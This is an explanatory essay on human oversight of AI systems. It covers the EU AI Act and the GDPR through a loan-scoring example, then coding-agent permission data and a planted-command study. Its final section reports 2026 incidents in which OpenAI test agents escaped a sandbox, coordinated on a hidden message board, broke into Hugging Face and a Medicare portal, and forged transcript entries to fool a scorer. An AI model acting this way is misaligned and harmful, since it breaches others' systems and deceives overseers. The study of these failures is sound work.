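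The benefit of a second reviewer depends heavily on the two checking each match "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1% of them. But if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and copies it half the time, both will confirm 5.5%. Even reviewers who never communicate may make the same mistake when two people look very alike, so a second reviewer probably helps less than the 1% figure suggests.

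The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it need not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, the 2024 text of the deployer's duties, includes a separate safeguard on police use of such a system to search recorded material for a particular suspect. Police need authorisation from a court or a suitable administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. As worded, that last condition requires something besides the match but doesn't specify a second reviewer.

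### The people the deployer must assign

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Without this duty, a bank could forbid its staff to use the override button that the provider built. If only head office can approve a loan to an applicant who scores below 50, a branch officer has no real authority over the score, even if her screen lets her override it.

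Neither article defines "support". It could reasonably include enough time, since an officer with one minute per file can't exercise most of the abilities Article 14 lists. But deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's measures, so a bank and a regulator may disagree about how many officers are enough.

The 2024 text of Article 26 also gives the bank, as deployer, duties that don't depend on the officer noticing anything in a single file. The bank must monitor the system's operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. To the extent it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights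 even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use of the system.

### Dates, guidance and standards

None of these duties applies to the bank yet. The high-risk rules for credit scoring were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026). The same date applies to the other uses in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

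One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the others, including the one on human oversight.

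Germany's standards institute, DIN, published an English version of a draft on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The draft has sections on how quickly an overseer must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible. It also has sections on testing for automation bias and on keeping the reviewers of a biometric match independent of each other, both of which Article 14 leaves vague.

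Criticism of such a draft may come too late to change its first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies that write the standards, announced an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final formal vote if the comment stage goes well. They would then deal with any comments in the next version. If the oversight draft takes this route, providers could start relying on a text with known faults.

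Official guidance on Article 14 is also incomplete. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Their section on general principles says that they are not binding and that further guidelines will cover the requirements for these systems and the duties of providers and deployers. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has produced a guide to Article 14, and an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers general guidance on overseeing AI systems.

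### One loan, two laws

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also affects the bank. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux note that many people read this as requiring a human in the loop. Going by the wording, Article 22's restriction depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires that a person be able to oversee the system effectively.

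Suppose an applicant scores 41 because her credit record still lists a debt she has repaid, and the bank has a clerk confirm every refusal. The clerk gets 480 refusals a day, or one a minute. He has had no training, sees only each applicant's name and score, and can't approve anyone who scores below 50, so he clicks "confirm" and the bank refuses this applicant.

The bank can say that a human is involved in every refusal, so on a literal reading its decisions aren't solely automated and arguably satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. But the arrangement plainly fails the AI Act, because the clerk can't interpret or override the score and lacks the training and authority that Article 26 requires.

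Now suppose the system sends the refusals itself, and a trained officer oversees it. She can open any file, see which entries lowered the score, reverse the refusal and halt the system. She opens 30 of the day's 480 files, finds the repaid debt in one and grants the loan. This could well satisfy Article 14 if checking 30 files was enough for the risks involved. But no person took part in the other 450 refusals, so the bank would still have to justify them under Article 22 of the GDPR.

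A judgment by the EU's Court of Justice weakens the clerk's position further. Baum and Laux report that in C-634/21, a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the court affirmed that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the score of 41 is the decision, it has already been made when the clerk clicks. His click is necessary for the refusal letter but doesn't affect the score, so it may not protect the bank even under Article 22.

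According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Under the draft, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a system into several parts, or into several agents that coordinate their actions, if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

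Baum and Laux conclude that a good switch under Article 14 may protect people better than the gate that Article 22 seems to require. This is true for the applicants whose files the officer opens, but less clearly so for the 450 whose files stay closed, because their protection depends on how she chooses her 30. If she picks them at random, an applicant with an error in her record has about a 6% chance of a review. Having a capable reviewer check every refusal would be better than either arrangement, but at 15 minutes a file, the bank would need 15 reviewers.

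### The article against the four conditions

Sterz and colleagues compared their four conditions for effective oversight with a nearly final version of the Act, which listed the same abilities as the current one. The abilities to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control. Understanding the system and interpreting its output correspond to epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias supports both epistemic access and self-control. The competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires contribute to epistemic access and causal power.

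Article 14 has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because the legal text covers what people do, not why they do it. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act's penalties give companies a strong reason to comply. But a fine on the bank may not affect the officer. If her bonus depends on closing 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each, and spending half an hour tracing a repaid debt uses up the time for almost four. The bank could meet every requirement listed in Article 14 and still give her a financial reason to ignore what she finds.

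They also found a gap in epistemic access, because Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, which may be just as important to understand. In the case of the applicant with the repaid debt, an officer who knows exactly how to interpret a score of 41 will still conclude that the applicant is a poor risk, because the system has correctly processed a record that is wrong. Article 26 may help by requiring the bank to use representative input data, but this duty applies only if the bank controls the data, and it doesn't ensure that the officer can check one person's record.

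Another criticism is that the list is a loose collection of items. They range from a stop button, which is a specific piece of equipment, to the ability to "properly understand" the system, which could be read in many ways. The list names automation bias but not hindsight bias, exhaustion or low motivation, which can also make an overseer ineffective. The provider has to enable each ability only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so it must work out case by case which ones its system needs.

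Standards will remove only some of this uncertainty. Sterz and colleagues note that following a standard creates a presumption of compliance, which a court can still examine in a dispute. The court would then have to decide whether the oversight was effective. It could use the four conditions to structure its analysis, but it couldn't decide the question from them alone because they leave "sufficient" undefined.

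### Whether such rules work

All this assumes that a capable, well-placed person can improve on the system's decisions. Green challenges that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. According to Sterz and colleagues, he examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others emphasise human discretion, as a Canadian directive on automated decision-making does, and still others call for oversight to be effective or meaningful.

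Critics such as Green argue that people miss a system's errors because they trust it too much, and override correct outputs because they overestimate their own judgement. Oversight may then do harm by legitimising a flawed system. For example, a bank may find it easier to defend flawed scoring software once an officer supervises it, even if she changes nothing.

An overseer who catches most of a system's errors can still make the results worse. Suppose the loan system gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. The officer reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but she also overturns 40 of the 950 correct decisions. The bank now makes 60 mistakes (20 she missed and 40 she introduced) instead of 50. If she catches 60% of the errors, she reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than about 3.2% of the correct decisions, and this limit becomes stricter as the system improves.

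Accuracy isn't Article 14's main aim, though. If the 30 errors she corrects are discriminatory refusals and the 40 she introduces are loans to people who will struggle to repay, she may have reduced the risk to fundamental rights while costing the bank money. To judge her work, the bank has to count each kind of mistake separately.

According to Sterz and colleagues, Green proposes moving towards institutional oversight and requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so. The bank would have to test its officers before introducing the software. It could plant known errors, such as repaid debts, among ordinary files and record how many the officers caught and how many correct decisions they overturned. The test would need to be fairly large, because an officer who caught 18 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to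 99%.

For many decisions, nobody knows the right answer. The bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Baum and Laux also note that regulators have no clear standard for what is "safe enough", and that the effect of oversight depends on the combination of technology, person and setting. An officer's performance on a test in a quiet room may be a poor guide to their performance at the end of a busy day. The draft European standard's section on testing for automation bias is a step toward what Green advocates, but testing during development can't replace testing in the bank.

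### What experiments have found

Baum and Laux report that Green and Chen's *The principles and limits of algorithm-in-the-loop decision making* (2019) found that showing people an algorithm's risk assessments can systematically change their decisions. In some cases the decisions became less accurate or less fair, even though a person formally made each one. This counts against rules that only require a human to be present.

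One likely cause is anchoring, in which the first figure a person sees pulls her judgment towards it. A judge who sees that a defendant has a high predicted risk of reoffending is more likely to reach the same conclusion, partly because she pays more attention to information that supports it. The loan officer who sees a 41 before she opens a file may read an ambiguous late payment as a bad sign.

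Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught a system's mistakes. One of these, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examines how people make decisions when they are shown erroneous algorithmic scores. People can therefore be useful overseers in some conditions, so it is worth asking what a provider or deployer could do to create those conditions.

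Training can help if it exposes overseers to a system's errors before they encounter them at work. Designers can also make people think about a case before they decide, or hide the system's output until they have formed a view. These designs seem to reduce anchoring, but people like them less and they take more time. If a loan officer has to assess every application before she sees its score, the bank saves little by using the software.

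Another method limits what the person decides. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A person picks from the set if it has several answers, and the system acts alone if it has only one. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the proposed set. The benefit is less obvious for loans, because a set that contains both "grant" and "refuse" rules nothing out. Under Article 14, the loan officer may also still need a way to override decisions the system made alone.

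Sterz and colleagues report Green's view that training people and showing them a system's confidence have helped inconsistently. Similarly, in the more recent Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the most successful form of help stopped working once the raters had more practice. A provider therefore can't assume that a feature that worked in one study will keep working for its customers.

### Oversight in layers

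Defenders of oversight rules can accept much of this. Sterz and colleagues warn against either abandoning human oversight or writing it into law before it is clear what effective oversight means. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14, properly interpreted, already rules out a reviewer who merely rubber-stamps the system's outputs. On this reading, evidence that a nominal reviewer fails is a reason to enforce the article rather than drop it.

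This reply works better against the example of the clerk than against that of the trained officer, who may also fail. Baum and Laux cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation often makes the remaining human work harder, because people have to stay alert to a process they no longer carry out and get less practice at. Moving the officer from gate to switch may therefore make her job more difficult. It is also ironic to ask people to supervise a system that a company bought because it expected the system to decide better than they do.

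Baum and Laux propose that an organisation divide oversight between individual decisions and wider patterns, much as the hospital does with its CT tool, and have someone else check that it follows the law and its own rules. This is especially useful when the person who works with the system is also the only one who could plausibly oversee it. A loan officer who relies on the score to get through her files is poorly placed to question it, but an independent reviewer at head office can do so. Baum and Laux also suggest designing the system to flag when the officer's judgment differs from an independent benchmark, so that agreeing with the score doesn't become a habit.

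The extra layer can reveal discrimination that reviews of individual cases may miss. Suppose 500 equally creditworthy people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans, and the system refuses 50 from one group and 80 from the other. It gives a plausible reason for each refusal, such as a short time at the current address, so an officer who reads the files one by one may find nothing wrong. Someone who compares the totals can see that the refusal rates are 10% and 16%. If the system treated both groups alike, a gap this large in the rates would appear by chance about once in 200 times. With a tenth of the data, 5 refusals against 8, the same gap in rates would appear by chance more than a third of the time.

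Layers don't remove the need for the evidence that Green wants. The reviewer at head office may be as overworked as the officer, and each may assume that the other is checking. But it is easier to test whether the reviewer can detect a known gap in a table of refusals than whether an officer can recognise an unfair refusal in a single file. If the reviewer finds a gap that suggests a risk to fundamental rights, Article 26 requires the bank to report it and suspend the system. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14 requires the bank to reopen the refusals it has already sent.

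## Coding agents that ask for permission

The bank's loan officer could count as an overseer without opening most files. Coding agents are AI systems that write and run software on a developer's computer, and developers who use them often begin with a stricter arrangement in which the agent asks before it acts. Suppose a developer wants an agent to repair a website's login page. The agent reads the code and proposes a command, such as one that runs the site's tests. She approves or refuses it. If she approves, the agent runs the command, reads the result and proposes the next step.

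Much of the published evidence on how people answer permission requests comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the original default, under which the agent asks for approval before every file write or shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A developer can relax this by writing rules that allow certain commands or by choosing a setting that skips the checks. She then no longer approves every command, but she can still interrupt the agent.

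The figures are Anthropic's own. They cover its own product, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that people interrupt less.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%, and the company inferred that many people were clicking without reading. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, so they do push back on a whole approach, though rejecting a plan may only mean that they would prefer another one.

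The 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

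Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that full automatic approval became more common as people gained experience with Claude Code. Among people who had used it fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran this way. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. The figures cover interactive sessions of people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

It also counted how often users interrupted Claude. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced people about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

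That is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some people may simply have changed a default they never liked. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the rest at the start.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections; in 17%, the user found the agent slow, stuck or excessive; and in 7%, the user had already received enough help. The rise from 5% to 9% therefore shows that experienced users stay involved, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions they stop.

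People seem to be less involved in more complex tasks. For agents that customers build on Anthropic's models, Claude found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### Oversight as signal detection

An approval rate is hard to interpret because it depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing oversight with signal detection theory. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives.

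Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. One reviewer reads nothing and refuses 7% at random, so he approves 93% and stops 0.7 harmful requests on average. Another reads every request and refuses 8 of the 10 harmful ones, along with 1% of the other 990, or about 10. She approves 98.2%, yet she stops more than eleven times as many harmful requests as he does.

A high approval rate therefore doesn't by itself show whether oversight works. Someone who refused 1.8% of the requests at random would also approve 98.2%, but would stop a harmful one only about once in every 5,600 requests.

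The theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful requests look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. In the basic version, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, the impressions from each group form a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

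d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H and F are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. For the reviewer who refuses at random, H and F are both 7%, so d′ is zero and he can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For the careful reviewer, d′ is 0.84 + 2.33, or about 3.2.

She could also catch more harmful requests by refusing on weaker evidence, without getting better at reading commands. To stop 95% of them at the same sensitivity, she would have to refuse about 6.4% of the harmless ones. Her approval rate would fall to 92.7%, almost the same as the rate for the man who reads nothing.

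How strict the developer should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a needless refusal wastes a minute and a harmful command destroys ten hours of work, she should refuse any request with more than about a one in 600 chance of being harmful. In this example, she would refuse about 15% of the harmless requests and approve about 84% of all requests. Few developers would tolerate that many refusals, and a developer has a reason to be more lenient if she deals with the interruptions while her employer bears most of the damage.

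Accuracy can mislead here too, as it did with the loan officer. The careful reviewer is right 98.8% of the time, slightly less often than someone who approves everything, who is right 99% of the time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the related point that studies of accuracy and reliance can miss whether a system's design has changed how much evidence people require. A permission screen could cause such a change if, for example, approving took one keystroke and refusing took a written explanation.

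### A planted command

Planting harmful requests is one way to measure how well people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Even if the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's automatic approver, a second model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's block rate stayed flat.

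Having both the testers and the model check each command would have added very little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so together they would have stopped 89.6%. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16, so the commands the model missed were apparently hard for people too.

This is strong evidence that a prompt alone is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how well a developer protects her own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands they refused but not how many harmless ones, so we can't tell whether they had poor sensitivity or a lenient threshold. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, roughly the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts of all kinds, their d′ was about 0.8, which is better than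 chance but far worse than the careful reviewer's.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic approver. This difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

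### More work than people can review

Even careful developers have limited attention. If each agent makes one request a minute and a developer needs ten seconds to judge each request, six agents will take up all her time.

Before a change enters a shared program, its author usually submits it as a pull request, which colleagues can examine, comment on and approve. This review comes later than the permission prompt, so it can keep bad code out of the product but can't undo a command that has already deleted something.

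*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Developers chose when to start using AI, so some of the increase may have other causes. The researchers' main estimate, which allows for company-wide changes, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

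The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by only 1.5, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

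These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. Of every 1,000 pull requests in early 2025, about 110 had no human review. By the later period, the 1,000 had become 3,100, and about 990 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment.

He and colleagues detected no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and pull request authors were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but reversals only reflect faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by undoing the change. They don't capture code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also take longer to find when fewer people read the code.

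The remaining human reviews also did not get faster. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the increase. The company kept pace by letting more work bypass human reviewers. Its conditions for adopting AI were also unusually favourable, with no limits on tool budgets, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on review.

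Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, about the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did show signs of AI. Among accounts the paper calls "fleet operators", it fell from about 50% to below 30%. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI and 46% for those without. Reviewers were therefore giving less attention even to code that people had apparently written themselves.

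*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. But reviewers do pay attention to agents' work in some cases. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those from people. Pull requests from all five also merged faster on average, but this may be because they were smaller and more focused, and so easier to approve.

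### When a second model approves

Anthropic introduced auto mode to address reviewer fatigue. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether a command may run. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October the company said it would extend this default to most Claude apps.

Most actions never reach the classifier. The system lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since a developer can review and reverse the edits. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If that decision is to block, it reasons through the case more carefully before making a final decision.

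Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the careful stage, which in effect required more evidence before blocking an action, cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of bad actions missed to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

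In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, if a developer says "clean up the PR", the agent may try to overwrite the project's shared history, and the classifier may treat the request as permission. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

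Like the predictor in Christiano's warehouse, the classifier judges what the developer has authorised without asking her. When it blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks her directly, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, she goes back to approving commands herself. But none of this happens when the classifier wrongly allows a harmful command. Christiano's coin, by contrast, would occasionally send her such a command, and a company could get a similar check by having people read a random sample of the commands the classifier allowed.

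The people the classifier replaces also helped to test it. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. If developers stop seeing individual commands, there will be fewer refusals to test the next version on, and its makers will rely more on invented attacks and on damage noticed later.

A second model also makes different mistakes from a person. It doesn't get tired, and Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of earlier commands. If the agent tries to cancel a job on a shared computer, the second model can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up, but the developer may recognise the job as a colleague's.

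Like the warehouse's predictor, the classifier makes the same mistakes for everyone who relies on it, so fixing it helps them all. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more information about the environment it was protecting, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The developer still chooses the task, and the classifier treats anything she hasn't authorised as forbidden. She can define which servers and storage the agent may trust and list actions it must never take, which makes her an anticipatory overseer. She can also interrupt the agent and answer its questions. How well she does this depends on what she knows. In a separate analysis, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction and succeeded more often. For risky changes to systems that customers rely on,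 the company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

She can also review the finished code. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro runs research agents in auto mode overnight and has pull requests ready for its engineers in the morning. The engineers are asked to review once, when they can see the whole change, which is better than being asked hundreds of times about single commands. But this only works if somebody reads the pull request, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people were by then leaving written comments on only about one in five.

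## Agents that acted before anyone noticed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running tens of thousands of agents in tests that software scored automatically. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to find that its agents were the likely cause. It took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare incident.

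The main sources on the Hugging Face incident are two reports from August. OpenAI's technical report covers what its staff noticed and how they responded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days, without payment. OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, so almost all the evidence about the human overseers comes from the company whose oversight failed.

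### Who was watching the test

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox without direct internet access and intended them to work alone. For the test, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells.

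No human had to approve the agents' actions in advance. Monitoring tools looked for suspicious activity on OpenAI's network and alerted on-call security staff, who could stop a test. OpenAI also had software that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had used this mainly on agents that write code for its own employees. The people who could stop the test would therefore hear about suspicious network activity but not about what the agents were planning.

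On 12 May, 60 days before the attack, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a server meant to supply them with software. Others found it and replied, and the server became a message board. OpenAI's staff then had several chances to recognise what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
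| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the network | A tool raised an alert about the scanning. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test could go on |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and replaced it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its tests on 7 July |
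| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to the link with Hugging Face |

By 5 July, six days before the attack, staff knew that agents in a test had taken control of a server. They handled it like any other break-in: they fixed the vulnerability, reported it to the developer of the server software, and let the tests resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or its significance, although one team had seen such activity in May and the staff on call had identified it on 27 June.

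These leaders had causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, since the company took the server offline on the day it found the break-in. They lacked another, epistemic access, even though other people in the company had the missing facts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

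OpenAI found the link to the attack on Hugging Face through an alert about activity inside its own network, not by investigating the attack. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The alert came two days later, and responders following it up found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the link.

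By then, people could still reverse some of the damage. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and a change that agents had proposed to its private code never went into use. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. But the agents had also run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, and nobody could undo their download of four private code repositories.

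Shutting down the research model took longer than stopping the test. OpenAI had shut down all known uses of the model by 23 July and stopped all training and use of it on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

### More records than people could read

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. One person spending 30 seconds on each message or file would need about 580 hours to read them all. OpenAI would have needed about 15 people working eight-hour shifts to read everything as it arrived.

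The agents' own transcripts are far longer. METR had about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). If each contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and about 65 working years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the reading also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in innocent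 terms. METR's team concedes that it had to defer substantially to these analyses and can't rule out deliberate deception in them.

But reading a small sample of the messages would have been enough to notice that something was wrong. By the afternoon of 11 July, most messages on the board were about the attack. Someone who spent five minutes reading ten at random would have had about a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one that mentioned it.

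A reviewer who didn't know about the board could also have found it by sampling agents at random. If the test involved 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 4% of the total, and a random sample of 100 would include at least one agent from the board 98% of the time. Christiano's coin is poor at finding rare failures, but this failure was common enough to find that way. The reviewer would still have had to find the relevant lines in a very long transcript, probably with software. Lack of review capacity is a better explanation for why the attack was so hard to reconstruct than for why OpenAI was slow to notice it.

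Sampling also depends on accurate records. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained a false entry, in which the agent appeared to run one command while it actually ran another. The false entries METR found were small, obvious trials. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs.

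The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Agents that had already worked out the answer could have submitted it and passed. Like Christiano's warehouse robots, they acted on a prediction of how someone would judge them, but they used the prediction to look for ways to get past the judge. Christiano had this kind of system in mind when he wrote that any oversight needs a system that will go along with it. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little or no sign that they were trying to fool people, though a false entry still misleads a person who reads it.

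### The Medicare portal

The second case involved a single agent and a much longer delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and was running inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

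OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

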